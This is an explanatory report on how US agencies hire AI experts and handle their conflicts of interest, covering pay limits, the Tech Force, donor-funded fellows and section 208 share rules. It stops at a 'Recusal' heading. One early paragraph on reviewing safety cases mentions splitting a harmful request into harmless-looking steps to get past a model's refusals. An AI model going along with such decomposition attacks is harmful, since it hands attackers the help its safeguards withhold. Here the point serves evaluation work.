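# How Regulators Recruit AI Experts and Handle Conflict-of-Interest Disputes

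## Why the experts regulators need usually have ties to industry

Government agencies that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) need people who can judge how AI systems work and where they might fail. Most people with that skill have worked for or hold shares in the companies that build these systems, or have publicly argued for or against them. When an agency appoints such an expert, someone can usually find grounds to object.

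In April 2026, the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead its AI testing institute, then gave the job to someone else (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The department said only that it was going in a different direction, but Straight Arrow News, in *Third AI leader out in a year*, attributed his removal after four days to his ties to Anthropic.

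An agency could avoid such quarrels by hiring people with no history in the industry, if enough of them could do the work.

### What technical staff do

Much of the work is reading documents that companies submit, such as safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by test results, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Suppose a developer reports in its safety case that its model refused 98% of requests for help with breaking into computer networks. A lawyer can check that the document covers every heading the rules require, but an engineer who has trained such models will want to know whether the test requests came from a public list that the model may have seen in training, and whether anyone tried splitting a request into harmless-looking steps. The engineer will also calculate that, at a 2% failure rate, an attacker who sends a thousand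 requests gets about twenty answers.

Nothing in the document prompts those questions. Noticing what a company left out is probably the hardest part of the job, because it requires knowing what a complete set of tests looks like, and people mostly learn that by running tests.

Staff also design their own tests. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models over their hacking abilities, then lifted the restriction after about two weeks. According to Mitchell in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said at the time that researchers from the department's institute had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is a company's account of its examiner's opinion, and it is useful evidence only if the researchers knew how to attack the safeguards and would have said so if they had broken through.

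Published material gives such staff less and less help. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, covers 95 notable models from 2025, which the research group Epoch AI selected based on technical advance, historical significance and citations. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the model size, amount of training data or length of training for several of their largest systems. An agency that can legally demand documents has an advantage over outside academics, but its staff still have to know which documents to ask for.

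Agencies still need lawyers and generalists to write decisions that survive in court. But an agency that employs no one else will end up asking the engineers at a company it regulates what the company's results mean. It could in principle train its generalists, but that takes years, and the most useful practice is on large models, which Stanford HAI found almost nobody outside industry produces. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models on their own, and universities made one.

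### Where AI researchers work

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched academic papers to Census Bureau employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

In the 68% figure, "industry" means any employer outside colleges and universities, including non-profits. But it excludes engineers who have never published a paper, most of whom presumably work for companies, so the share may well be higher among everyone with the relevant skills. The figure also dates from 2019, which is a long time ago in this field.

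Stanford HAI reports that of the AI PhDs who graduated in the United States and Canada in 2024, 288 (about 63%) went into industry, 145 (about 32%) into academia and 9 (about 2%) into government. The rest were self-employed, unemployed or in some other position.

Among graduates who entered one of those three sectors, industry's share fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, because the number going into academia nearly doubled while the number going into industry barely changed. Stanford HAI takes this as evidence against a "brain drain" from universities. The shift has helped regulators less, because government's share, though up from a low of 0.7% in 2021, still amounts to nine people across two countries and every level of government.

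Agencies can recruit from universities to some extent, but academics often have industry ties too. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics draw a growing share of their income from second jobs, and that moves from academia to industry sped up after 2017. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar researchers whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. So the academics an agency would most like to hire are also somewhat more likely to leave for a large firm. Outsiders then have less access to their knowledge, because the researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues tracked into industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year.

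It is hard to establish whether this amounts to a shortage. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) concluded that nobody can measure the gap between supply and demand for computing PhDs because the data do not exist. US officials have nonetheless complained of a shortage for years, usually blaming higher pay in private laboratories. Frazier's *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025) points out that governments are also partly to blame. In February 2025 the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the AI institute's parent body.

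### Conflict, bias, appearance and capture

If most candidates have ties to industry, a regulator has to decide which ties matter. The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. In 1993 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described it as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes a version in which the primary interest might be a patient's welfare or the validity of research, and the secondary interest financial gain. For an official at an AI regulator, the primary interest would be a sound decision about public safety.

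In 2009, the Institute of Medicine, a part of the National Academies that advised the US government on health, adjusted the wording to refer to circumstances that create "a risk" of undue influence. This makes clear that a conflict is not evidence of a bad decision. An official who owns shares in a company has a conflict even if she rules against it. *Conflicts of Interest (COI)*, guidance from the Office of Research Integrity, the US body that polices research misconduct, attributes a conflict to a person's situation rather than their actions, and adds that a conflict is not intrinsically bad.

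Sources agree less about what counts as a secondary interest. The Institute of Medicine's list, reproduced in Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest*, includes not only money but also career advancement, personal recognition and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. The Office of Research Integrity's definition is broader and covers any commitment, goal or value, such as protecting the environment. *The Role of Intellectual Beliefs and Professional Culture* (Shackel, 2017) examines beliefs as a potential source of conflict.

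The broadest of these definitions includes values. By that standard, everyone with an opinion about AI has a conflict, and the term no longer distinguishes one candidate from another. Conflicts over values are also harder to remedy, because an official can sell shares within a week but can't dispose of a conviction that way. Ethics rules focus on money largely because officials can count it and get rid of it, not because it sways people more than ambition or friendship does.

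It therefore helps to keep four complaints apart:

- A financial conflict of interest exists when an official's decision could change the value of something that the official, or someone close to them, owns or is owed.
- A bias objection is the claim that an appointee's stated views or past work, and not their money, make them unable to judge fairly.
- An appearance of partiality exists when a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would doubt the official's fairness, even if the official is in truth perfectly fair.
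- Regulatory capture is a fault of a whole agency: a habit of serving the industry it oversees at the public's expense.

We can test these distinctions with three hypothetical appointees, Vera, Tomas and Ines, who all join an agency that must decide whether a developer called Halden may release a new model.

Vera holds Halden shares worth $200,000. If a delay would cut the share price by 10%, voting for one would cost her $20,000. She has a financial conflict of interest, however honest she is. She might even lean against Halden to prove her independence, which would also distort the decision. Selling the shares ends the conflict, though some outsiders may keep doubting her for a while.

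Tomas has no financial stake in the decision but has campaigned against Halden for three years, so Halden's complaint is a bias objection. The objection is weaker if he said "Developers should test models before release", because most people who know the subject hold some policy view of that kind. It is stronger if he said "Halden must never release this model", which is close to what lawyers call prejudgment, meaning that an official has already made up their mind on the matter to be decided. Tomas also has a financial conflict if a campaign group still pays him a salary and its donations rise with every defeat for Halden.

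Ines hopes to work for Halden next. She holds no shares, has published no opinions and has not contacted the company. She has no financial conflict under the definition above, because Halden owes her nothing yet. She also doesn't appear partial, since outsiders don't know what she hopes for. But the Institute of Medicine lists career advancement as a secondary interest, and a well-paid job could easily be worth more to her than $20,000. She may be the most likely of the three to go easy on Halden, and she will have nothing to report on disclosure forms until she starts talking to the company about a job. One person in her position probably does little harm, but an agency with many of them could gradually be captured by industry without anyone breaking a rule.

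Past employment, the reported objection to Burns, can raise different complaints. A former employee who kept shares has a financial conflict, but even one who kept none may be accused of bias or appear partial, and selling assets would not resolve either problem.

### What four US agencies can do

How much a conflict matters depends on what the official has the power to decide.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets national safety standards for vehicles. It also runs crash tests and publishes the results, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It does not approve cars before sale, but it can investigate a defect and order a recall.

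The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and it can ground the aircraft later. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new medicines and high-risk medical devices, including devices that rely on AI, can be sold, and it can withdraw an approval.

The US AI institute can do none of this. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and had given it a third name (CAISSI) by November 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), its job is to develop ways to test and evaluate AI and to support standards for advanced systems. Companies cooperate voluntarily, and the institute cannot stop a release. Its budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Its findings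 can still matter because the Commerce Department can compel companies to act, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

### Competence and legitimacy

Competence and legitimacy are useful standards for judging any way of choosing and screening experts. Competence is an agency's ability to understand, test and challenge what companies tell it. Legitimacy means that the public, the companies and the courts accept its decisions as fair.

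The best evidence of an agency's competence is a fault it found that the company had not reported. Producing its own test results, or asking questions that lead a company to rerun a test, also suggests competence. Staff numbers and impressive CVs are weaker evidence. A record of finding no faults is ambiguous, because the products may be good or the agency may be unable to detect bad ones.

Legitimacy is harder to measure, because the public, companies and courts can disagree. Surveys show part of the public's view. The blog Analytics Drift, summarising the AI Index, reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest figure among the countries surveyed. That question concerns government as a whole, so it is only a rough guide to trust in any one agency. Companies show acceptance by complying without suing, and courts by upholding challenged decisions. Industry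 approval alone doesn't show that an agency is legitimate, because a captured agency would have it too.

The two standards often conflict in a single appointment. Hiring an engineer with five years at a developer adds competence but somewhat reduces trust in the agency among that developer's critics, while hiring a well-informed campaigner reduces trust among the companies. Excluding both protects the agency's legitimacy only until it misses a serious problem.

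Outsiders can apply either standard only if they can see the agency's work, and the US AI institute has stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported in November 2026. Members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the institute will soften or withhold findings in deference to the technology industry. Others expect the closer link to the president to bring it more prominence, and perhaps more money.

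## How agencies hire and borrow technical experts

A US agency that wants an AI expert can hire one permanently, appoint one for a fixed term, pay one for occasional advice or borrow one from another organisation. Permanent hiring is slow, and the jobs pay far less than AI companies do. The alternatives ease those problems, but under several of them the expert still has a job, salary or shares outside government.

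### Ordinary hiring and its pay ceiling

Most federal jobs belong to the "competitive service", which is generally open to any US citizen who meets the published qualifications. The agency advertises the post, rates and ranks the applicants, gives preference to eligible veterans and chooses from the top group. This takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis of a newer hiring programme by the legal research group LawAI. A security clearance can add two to six months or more, and a good engineer may well accept another offer in the meantime.

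The agency pays the salary from its own budget under the General Schedule (GS), which has 15 grades of ten steps each. Congress caps GS pay at the salary of a fairly senior political appointee. In Washington, an employee reaches that cap at the sixth step of grade 15, so the last four steps bring no raise. Agencies can pay somewhat more for senior scientific and technical posts that don't mainly involve managing people.

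The government figures below are 2026 rates from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM, the government's personnel agency) and the Federal Register. The company figure comes from Anthropic's share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026).

| Post | Annual amount |
| --- | --- |
| GS-14, Washington | $143,913 to $187,093 |
| GS-15, Washington | $169,279 to $197,200 |
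| Senior scientific or technical post | up to $228,000 |
| Average cost of an Anthropic employee | about $1,283,000 |

Anthropic's average cost per employee was $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, and the table shows that figure multiplied by twelve. At that rate, the company spends as much as the GS maximum on an average employee in less than two months.

The comparison overstates the gap in take-home pay. The Anthropic figure is the cost to the company and includes shares, while the government salaries exclude pensions and health insurance. A few very large packages also raise the average. But an employee who cost Anthropic half the average would still cost more than three times the GS maximum. Anthropic is not unusual, since OpenAI's share awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that Fortune (2026) quotes.

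### Faster appointments

OPM can let agencies skip much of the ordinary hiring process when it finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need to hire. An agency with this "direct-hire authority" still advertises the job, but it can appoint any qualified applicant without ranking the rest. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* explains that veterans' preference does not apply either.

In December 2023, OPM opened direct hire for several AI occupations across the government. These include computer scientists and IT specialists from grade 9 to grade 15, according to PSHRA's *OPM approves direct hire authority to aid AI talent search*. Government Executive (2024) reported that the permission lasts through 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. It remained in effect after the change of president. In December 2025, Hinton (2025) reminded agencies in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and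 Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence* that they could use direct hire for AI jobs.

Direct hire shortens the delay but pays the same GS salaries. It also leaves the agency to decide who is qualified, which is hard for a personnel office that has never hired an AI engineer. A bipartisan "AI Talent" bill introduced in Congress on 10 December 2025 would help hiring teams assess such candidates, but it had not passed when LawAI wrote about it in early 2026.

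Agencies can also appoint people to the "excepted service", outside the competitive system. Schedule A, one part of it, covers jobs that OPM considers impractical to fill through ordinary competition. LawAI thinks an agency could complete a Schedule A appointment in a few weeks if it had enough staff to assess the candidates. OPM also approved Schedule A for the 2023–24 hiring drive, but only for temporary staff who supported AI work, such as people running workforce studies, not for AI engineers. A separate clause covers fellowship and exchange appointments, which usually end after a fixed term and give no right to a permanent job.

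### Paying above the scale

Most pay supplements need no permission from OPM, and agencies can combine them. In an example from OPM's *Pay and leave flexibilities for recruitment and retention*, an agency uses direct hire, starts the new employee above the lowest step of the grade and adds a recruitment bonus. HR Dive reported that, to keep AI staff from leaving, an agency can add up to 25% to an individual's basic salary, or up to 10% for a group, even if nobody has another job offer.

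A 25% retention payment raises the pay of someone at the GS maximum by $49,300, to $246,500. That is still less than a fifth of what an average Anthropic employee costs. Agencies can also ask for special rates, which raise pay across a hard-to-fill occupation, or critical pay, which raises pay for a single post above the usual ceiling. Hinton notes that both need OPM's approval. A few agencies, including the FDA, have their own pay authorities.

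An agency's budget may limit hiring more than the pay rules do. At $246,500 each, forty engineers would cost $9.86 million a year, nearly the whole budget of the US AI institute, which also has to pay for computing.

### Part-time advisers and staff on loan

An expert who won't give up an outside job can serve as a special government employee for up to 130 days in any 365-day period. This status determines which ethics rules apply. The agency appoints the person separately, usually as a consultant or advisory committee member, and can do so without a competitive hiring process. Some of these advisers work unpaid, and others earn a daily rate from the agency. Because 130 days is half a normal working year, the arrangement suits reviewing a test plan better than running the tests. The adviser's main income still comes from elsewhere, often from the industry the agency regulates.

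The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets agencies borrow people full-time from universities, state and local governments and qualifying non-profits, but not from companies. The person must have worked for the lending organisation for at least 90 days. A loan lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. The loan requires a signed agreement instead of a hiring competition, so the timing depends mostly on how quickly the two organisations settle the terms, including how much of the salary, if any, the agency pays.

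Borrowing experts is one of the few ways around the pay ceiling, because a professor on loan can keep a university salary that exceeds it. But when the loan ends, the professor leaves and the agency has to start again with someone new. Borrowed professors may also have ties to industry, since many AI academics have second jobs there. And a non-profit that lends an employee for free may have views on the policies that employee will work on.

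### The 2023–24 hiring drive and the 2025 cuts

President Biden ordered a government-wide AI hiring drive in October 2023, and the Office of Personnel Management authorized direct hiring for AI jobs partly to support it. Frazier writes that the White House had reported 250 hires by October 2024, and that officials planned to hire over 500 more people by September 2025.

Few of the recruits seem to have worked on regulating AI. The examples in Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* are of people who used AI to shorten Social Security waiting times, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care.

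Most of them soon left. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who helped hire about 250 AI experts, told Bennett in spring 2025 that about 10% of them, or roughly 25 people, were still in the federal government. Quirarte had resigned 23 days into the new administration, so the figure is an estimate made without access to personnel records. But several other former officials agreed that the administration had pushed out most of the group.

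Many of the AI hires were easy to remove when the cuts began in February 2025 because they were still on probation, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Managers can dismiss new federal employees with little process during this period. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led at the time. Bennett reports that DOGE also dismissed staff on fixed terms and closed or took over the technology offices where some of the recruits worked.

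The government as a whole lost far more technologists than the drive had hired. More than 20,000 left in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*. Defense One (2026) found that only about 450 of them were laid off, while many others retired, resigned or accepted an offer to leave with pay. Deirdre Mulligan, a former Biden official, told Bennett that many people would now "think twice" about government work. That seems likely, because job security was one of the few advantages agencies had over AI companies.

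### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration began recruiting technologists again on 15 December 2025, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the US Tech Force. OPM planned a first cohort of about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, on two-year terms at $150,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'*. OPM finds and screens the candidates, but each agency employs its own recruits and pays them from its existing budget.

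The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) describes how the department, which houses the US AI institute, hires technical fellows. Fellows normally join at GS-14 under Schedule A. Candidates face a standard technical test, a CV screen and pass-or-fail interviews, and a bureau then picks from those who remain. The department can extend an appointment to four years in total.

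The list of participants that OPM published at the launch also includes the departments of Transportation and Health and Human Services, which contain NHTSA, the FAA and the FDA. The programme could therefore in principle supply staff to all four of the US agencies that oversee AI products, but its main purpose is to modernise the government's own computer systems. LawAI notes that the Tech Force does not list testing advanced AI models among its advertised project types, and argues that adding it would attract stronger applicants.

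Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government. Interest in Tech Force was high at first. In January 2026 Kupor said that more than 35,000 people had expressed interest, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). He expected no trouble finding agencies to take the recruits, and said "our big challenge is supply".

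On 2 June, Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that three Tech Force pools held 911 vetted candidates, and urged them to choose faster. OPM had aimed for the first start dates in March, but only about 60 people were at work in June. By 17 November the number had reached about 500, half the goal of 1,000, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the programme was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach the goal.

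Officials who tried to use the Tech Force blamed the hiring process. Dawn Zimmer, the chief information officer at the Department of Energy, said it took a long time to get recruits started even after the programme had found them. Pete Waterman, the director of the federal programme FedRAMP, wrote in a post that veterans' preference made hiring difficult, and his agency temporarily put him on leave afterwards. OPM applies that preference to Tech Force candidates, though direct hire would have avoided it.

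Money may have been another obstacle. LawAI warned early on that some agencies would struggle to find funds at short notice, and suggested that Congress set money aside. It also pointed to an older program, the Presidential Management Fellows, in which OPM chose finalists and agencies decided whether to hire them. On average, half of the finalists in the program's last ten years never got a federal job, perhaps partly because agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each one they hired.

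OPM has kept expanding the effort anyway. The Pentagon started its own branch in June, as Graham (2026) describes in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*. In August OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that early-career workers make up at least 33% of outside hires, according to Newhouse (2026) in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*.

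Brookings argues that fixed-term recruits are useful but cannot replace permanent staff, partly because colleagues who dislike a change can wait for them to leave. Fixed terms can also create a conflict of interest at a regulator. Kupor (2025), in *Making Government Cool Again*, promised fellows an exclusive recruiting fair with the partner companies at the end of their two years. A fellow at a regulator could therefore be hoping for a job at a company under review, like Ines in the earlier example.

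### Managers on leave from their companies

Most of the public argument has been about the people who will supervise the fellows. OPM wants more than 100 engineering managers from over 20 partner companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They take unpaid leave, work full-time for the government and can then return to their old jobs. They don't have to sell their shares, and the Justice Department has cleared them to keep unvested shares.

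At the Commerce Department, partner companies nominate candidates, who apply through links that do not show up in public job searches. The department requires a detailed analysis of a candidate's duties, because fellows may not work on matters that directly and predictably affect their own finances or their company's.

Kupor starts from the age of the federal workforce, where about 7% of employees are under 30, compared with 22% elsewhere. He thinks young engineers will come if a spell in government no longer commits them to a career there, and that they need good managers, whom the companies have. He accepts that drawing on company managers carries some risk of conflicts. "I know the ethics lawyers hate me when I say this", he said in January, adding that the problems were manageable. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*,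 that government too often rejects an idea because of a small risk without considering the possible gain. He said OPM would not let someone from a company make purchasing decisions.

Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that an official who advises on AI while holding AI shares "would have been a no-go" in that administration. OPM addresses such conflicts by having managers recuse themselves from any matter affecting their company. Painter doubted that anyone could judge how well this would work without knowing what the managers would do. Rob Shriver, a former acting director of OPM, asked what rules would guard against conflicts. He thought the question was more pressing after DOGE staff had taken sensitive data from agencies without following normal procedures.

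Other critics questioned whether the programme was needed at all. Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked why the government was replacing its own staff with people who might still be "beholden to an outside employer". Max Stier of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works on the civil service, said the 2025 cuts had fallen disproportionately on young, technically skilled employees, the group Kupor now wants to recruit.

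Kupor's safeguard makes sense for a team that rebuilds tax software, where a manager could most obviously help an employer by steering a contract to it. It would be much less effective at a regulator. A manager on leave from OpenAI who joined the US AI institute could stay out of every test of OpenAI's models, but a testing standard for all advanced models would still affect OpenAI, and a harsh report on Anthropic could help OpenAI. A manager who stayed out of those as well would have little work left to do. The case for borrowing company managers is therefore reasonable for the government's own computer systems but weak for overseeing AI developers.

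### Fellowships paid for by donors

Non-profits also place experts in government as fellows. The non-profit selects and pays them, usually for a year or two, so the host office gets skilled help for free. Scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since the 1970s with little controversy. AI fellowships became contentious because some donors have strong views about the technology or a financial stake in it.

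The best-known dispute concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022 that places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows, including some in offices that were working on AI legislation. The foundation has long funded work on the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

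Critics thought the fellows would turn lawmakers' attention towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that the resulting rules, such as licences for the most advanced models, would protect the leading developers from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

Horizon responds that it takes no policy positions, that its funders do not choose the fellows or their placements, and that fellows work for the host office and follow its instructions.

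Politico established who funded the fellows and where they worked, but it inferred that donors steered legislation through them. Horizon responded about direct instructions to fellows, but not about how fellows are selected. A programme that attracts people who already worry about catastrophic risk can shift a debate without telling them what to say. The host office's control over a fellow is a weak check when nobody else there understands the subject, which is the case in the offices that most need fellows.

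Complaints about the donor's opinions are complaints about bias, and a host could partly address them by taking fellows from programmes with different outlooks. A donor with a commercial stake is harder to excuse. In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Those companies stood to gain or lose directly from the laws the senators were considering.

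## How US law deals with an expert's money

US ethics law usually lets an expert who owns AI shares take a government job, but it limits what she can work on while she owns them. She discloses her assets, and an ethics official compares them with her duties. If they conflict, she must sell the asset, stay out of the matter, or rely on an exemption or a waiver.

### Disclosure

Most high-ranking officials file a public financial report every year and report certain trades as they make them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*. The reports also cover the official's spouse and dependent children. Newcomers above a certain salary, including nominees who need Senate confirmation, must also disclose past clients, past employers and positions in organisations, according to the service's *Entering the Executive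 Branch of Government*.

Some lower-ranking employees, usually including engineers on the General Schedule, file confidential reports instead. The agency's ethics officials review both kinds. Outsiders see only the public reports, which give values in wide bands, so they may learn that an official sold shares in a company but not exactly how much the shares were worth.

### What section 208 forbids

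The main conflict-of-interest law is section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal statute. An executive branch official breaks it by taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which she knows she has a financial interest. Under the statute's regulations, the matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on that interest. The law applies to special government employees as well as regular staff.

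An official takes part personally if she works on the matter herself or actively supervises someone who does. Her part is substantial if it has real significance for the matter. A single approval at a critical step can be enough, even though a series of minor contributions may not be. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) gives the example of a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company her agency is investigating. She can still tell the investigators how many people they have room to hire, because that question is peripheral to the case.

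A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them. A regulation that applies only to meat-packing plants qualifies, but a safety rule for every US employer does not. A government test of one company's AI model is clearly a particular matter. A testing standard for the handful of companies that build the most advanced models probably is too, but a national plan to teach AI skills in schools probably isn't.

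An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the decision and the official's gain or loss, and predictable if there is a real, not speculative, possibility that it will occur. The amount doesn't matter. An official who owns shares in a company can't argue that a decision is too small to move the share price. *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, which writes these regulations, treats a direct and predictable effect on a company's finances as an effect on its shareholders.

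A fixed pension from a former employer does not always create a conflict under section 208. The regulations describe an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency who will receive $500 a month from a waste company where he used to work. He can check whether the company obeys hazardous waste rules without breaking section 208, because nothing suggests that his findings would stop it from paying him. Under a separate rule, he should still consider whether a reasonable person would question his impartiality.

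Other people's interests can also disqualify an official. Section 208 covers the interests of her spouse, minor children and general partners in a business, any organisation she serves as an employee, officer, director or trustee, and anyone with whom she is negotiating or has arranged a future job. Ines, who hoped to work for Halden in the earlier example, would come under section 208 as soon as she began negotiating with the company. The section does not cover the interests of parents, adult children or former employers.

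A company manager on leave has a much bigger conflict-of-interest problem than a former employee because he is still employed by the company. The law treats the company's financial interests as his, even if he owns none of its shares.

Prosecutions are rare. As of August, TRAC, a project that tracks federal enforcement, listed two for the 2026 fiscal year on its page *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. In practice, the law probably depends much more on agency ethics officials than on prosecutors.

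### Exemptions for small holdings

The Office of Government Ethics can exempt financial interests that are too remote or too small to matter. It exempts diversified mutual funds whatever their value, so an official with $100,000 in such a fund can work on a matter that affects a company in it. If a fund concentrates on one industry, the exemption covers only holdings of up to $50,000 for matters affecting that industry.

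The limits for shares depend on the matter, and the official has to add in what her spouse and minor children own:

- If the matter involves specific parties, and one or more of the companies is a party, the family can own up to $15,000 of shares in all the companies affected.
- If the companies are not parties but the matter affects them, the limit is $25,000. An adviser with $20,000 of shares in a drug company can therefore help review a competitor's drug.
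- For general rules, the limit is $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all the companies affected.

The Office of Government Ethics set the $15,000 limit in March 2002, raising it from $5,000 in *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*. None of the advisories it listed from July 2023 to June 2026 announces a change to these amounts.

The share exemptions cover only publicly traded companies, meaning those that have registered their shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and listed them on an exchange. An official can check the price of a listed share each day and can usually sell whatever exceeds the limit, while a stake in a private company may have no agreed price and no buyer. Some agencies also ban their staff from owning certain assets, and the exemptions don't apply to those assets unless the agency waives its ban.

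### An engineer with 1,000 Anthropic shares

Suppose Ruth, an engineer, leaves Anthropic with 1,000 shares and joins the US AI institute. Neither she nor her family owns shares in any other AI company.

Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, Ruth could not have used the small-holding exemptions, even for a single share. Selling would also have been difficult. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned would-be buyers and sellers about unauthorised deals and said it did not let special purpose vehicles, which outsiders commonly use to pool money for private shares, buy its stock. In practice, Ruth would have had to recuse herself from matters affecting Anthropic or ask for a waiver.

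The listing made the exemptions available, but Ruth's holding is far too large for them. At the offer price of $83 a share, it is worth $83,000. By 4 December the price was about 45% higher, according to Fortune, so the holding was worth roughly $120,000, or $120 a share. The table shows how many shares she could keep at each price.

| Ruth's work | Limit | Shares at $83 | Shares at 45% more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
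| Testing an Anthropic model | $15,000 | 180 | 124 |
| Testing a rival's model, if the result would also affect Anthropic | $25,000 | 301 | 207 |
| Writing a standard for all developers of advanced models | $25,000 in one company | 301 | 207 |

Suppose Ruth sells 820 shares at $83 and keeps 180, worth $14,940. If the price rises 34 cents, she is over the limit for testing Anthropic's models. At the December price, her 180 shares are worth about $21,700, and she would need to sell another 56 to qualify again.

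The regulations describe a similar case, in which the value of an official's shares rises from less than $15,000 to $17,500 while he is monitoring a contract. Once he learns this, he has to stop work on the matter, get a waiver or sell the excess. He can avoid the problem by telling his broker in advance to sell whenever the holding passes $15,000.

The limit could matter within hours of an AI company's listing. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and had fallen to $88.30 by the close on 20 November. Ruth's 180 shares would have exceeded the limit at both prices. She would do better to keep about 100, which would stay within the limit until the price passed $150.

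But she may not be free to sell 820 shares right away. Companies that go public usually agree with their banks to a "lock-up", a period when existing shareholders cannot sell. Anthropic's prospectus let staff, former staff, consultants and directors other than founders sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. A filing from 10 November capped those sales at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

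If that cap applied equally to each person, Ruth could sell 100 shares on the first day and would still own 900, worth $74,700 at the offer price. MarketWatch lists later releases on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, with more after the company's annual results and over the following year. Until Ruth can sell enough shares, she must stay out of Anthropic matters or get a waiver.

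### Selling and the tax on a sale

An official can choose to sell an asset that creates a conflict of interest. Her agency can also order her to sell an asset if a law or agency rule prohibits holding it, or if the agency finds that it substantially conflicts with her duties or the agency's mission. Once she has sold the asset, section 208 no longer bars her from the matter because of it.

The sale may bring a large tax bill. If Ruth's shares cost her $3 each, selling 820 of them at $83 produces a gain of $65,600. At a federal tax rate of 15%, she would owe $9,840.

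Congress created a tax deferral so that this cost would not deter people from public service. An official can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture before she sells. If she then puts the proceeds into US Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days of the sale, she postpones the tax until she sells those investments.

An official who sells before getting the certificate loses the deferral. Special government employees cannot use it. A part-time adviser who sells assets to take a job of at most 130 days a year might therefore owe millions in tax at once, which gives a wealthy adviser a strong reason to ask for a waiver instead.

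### Recusal

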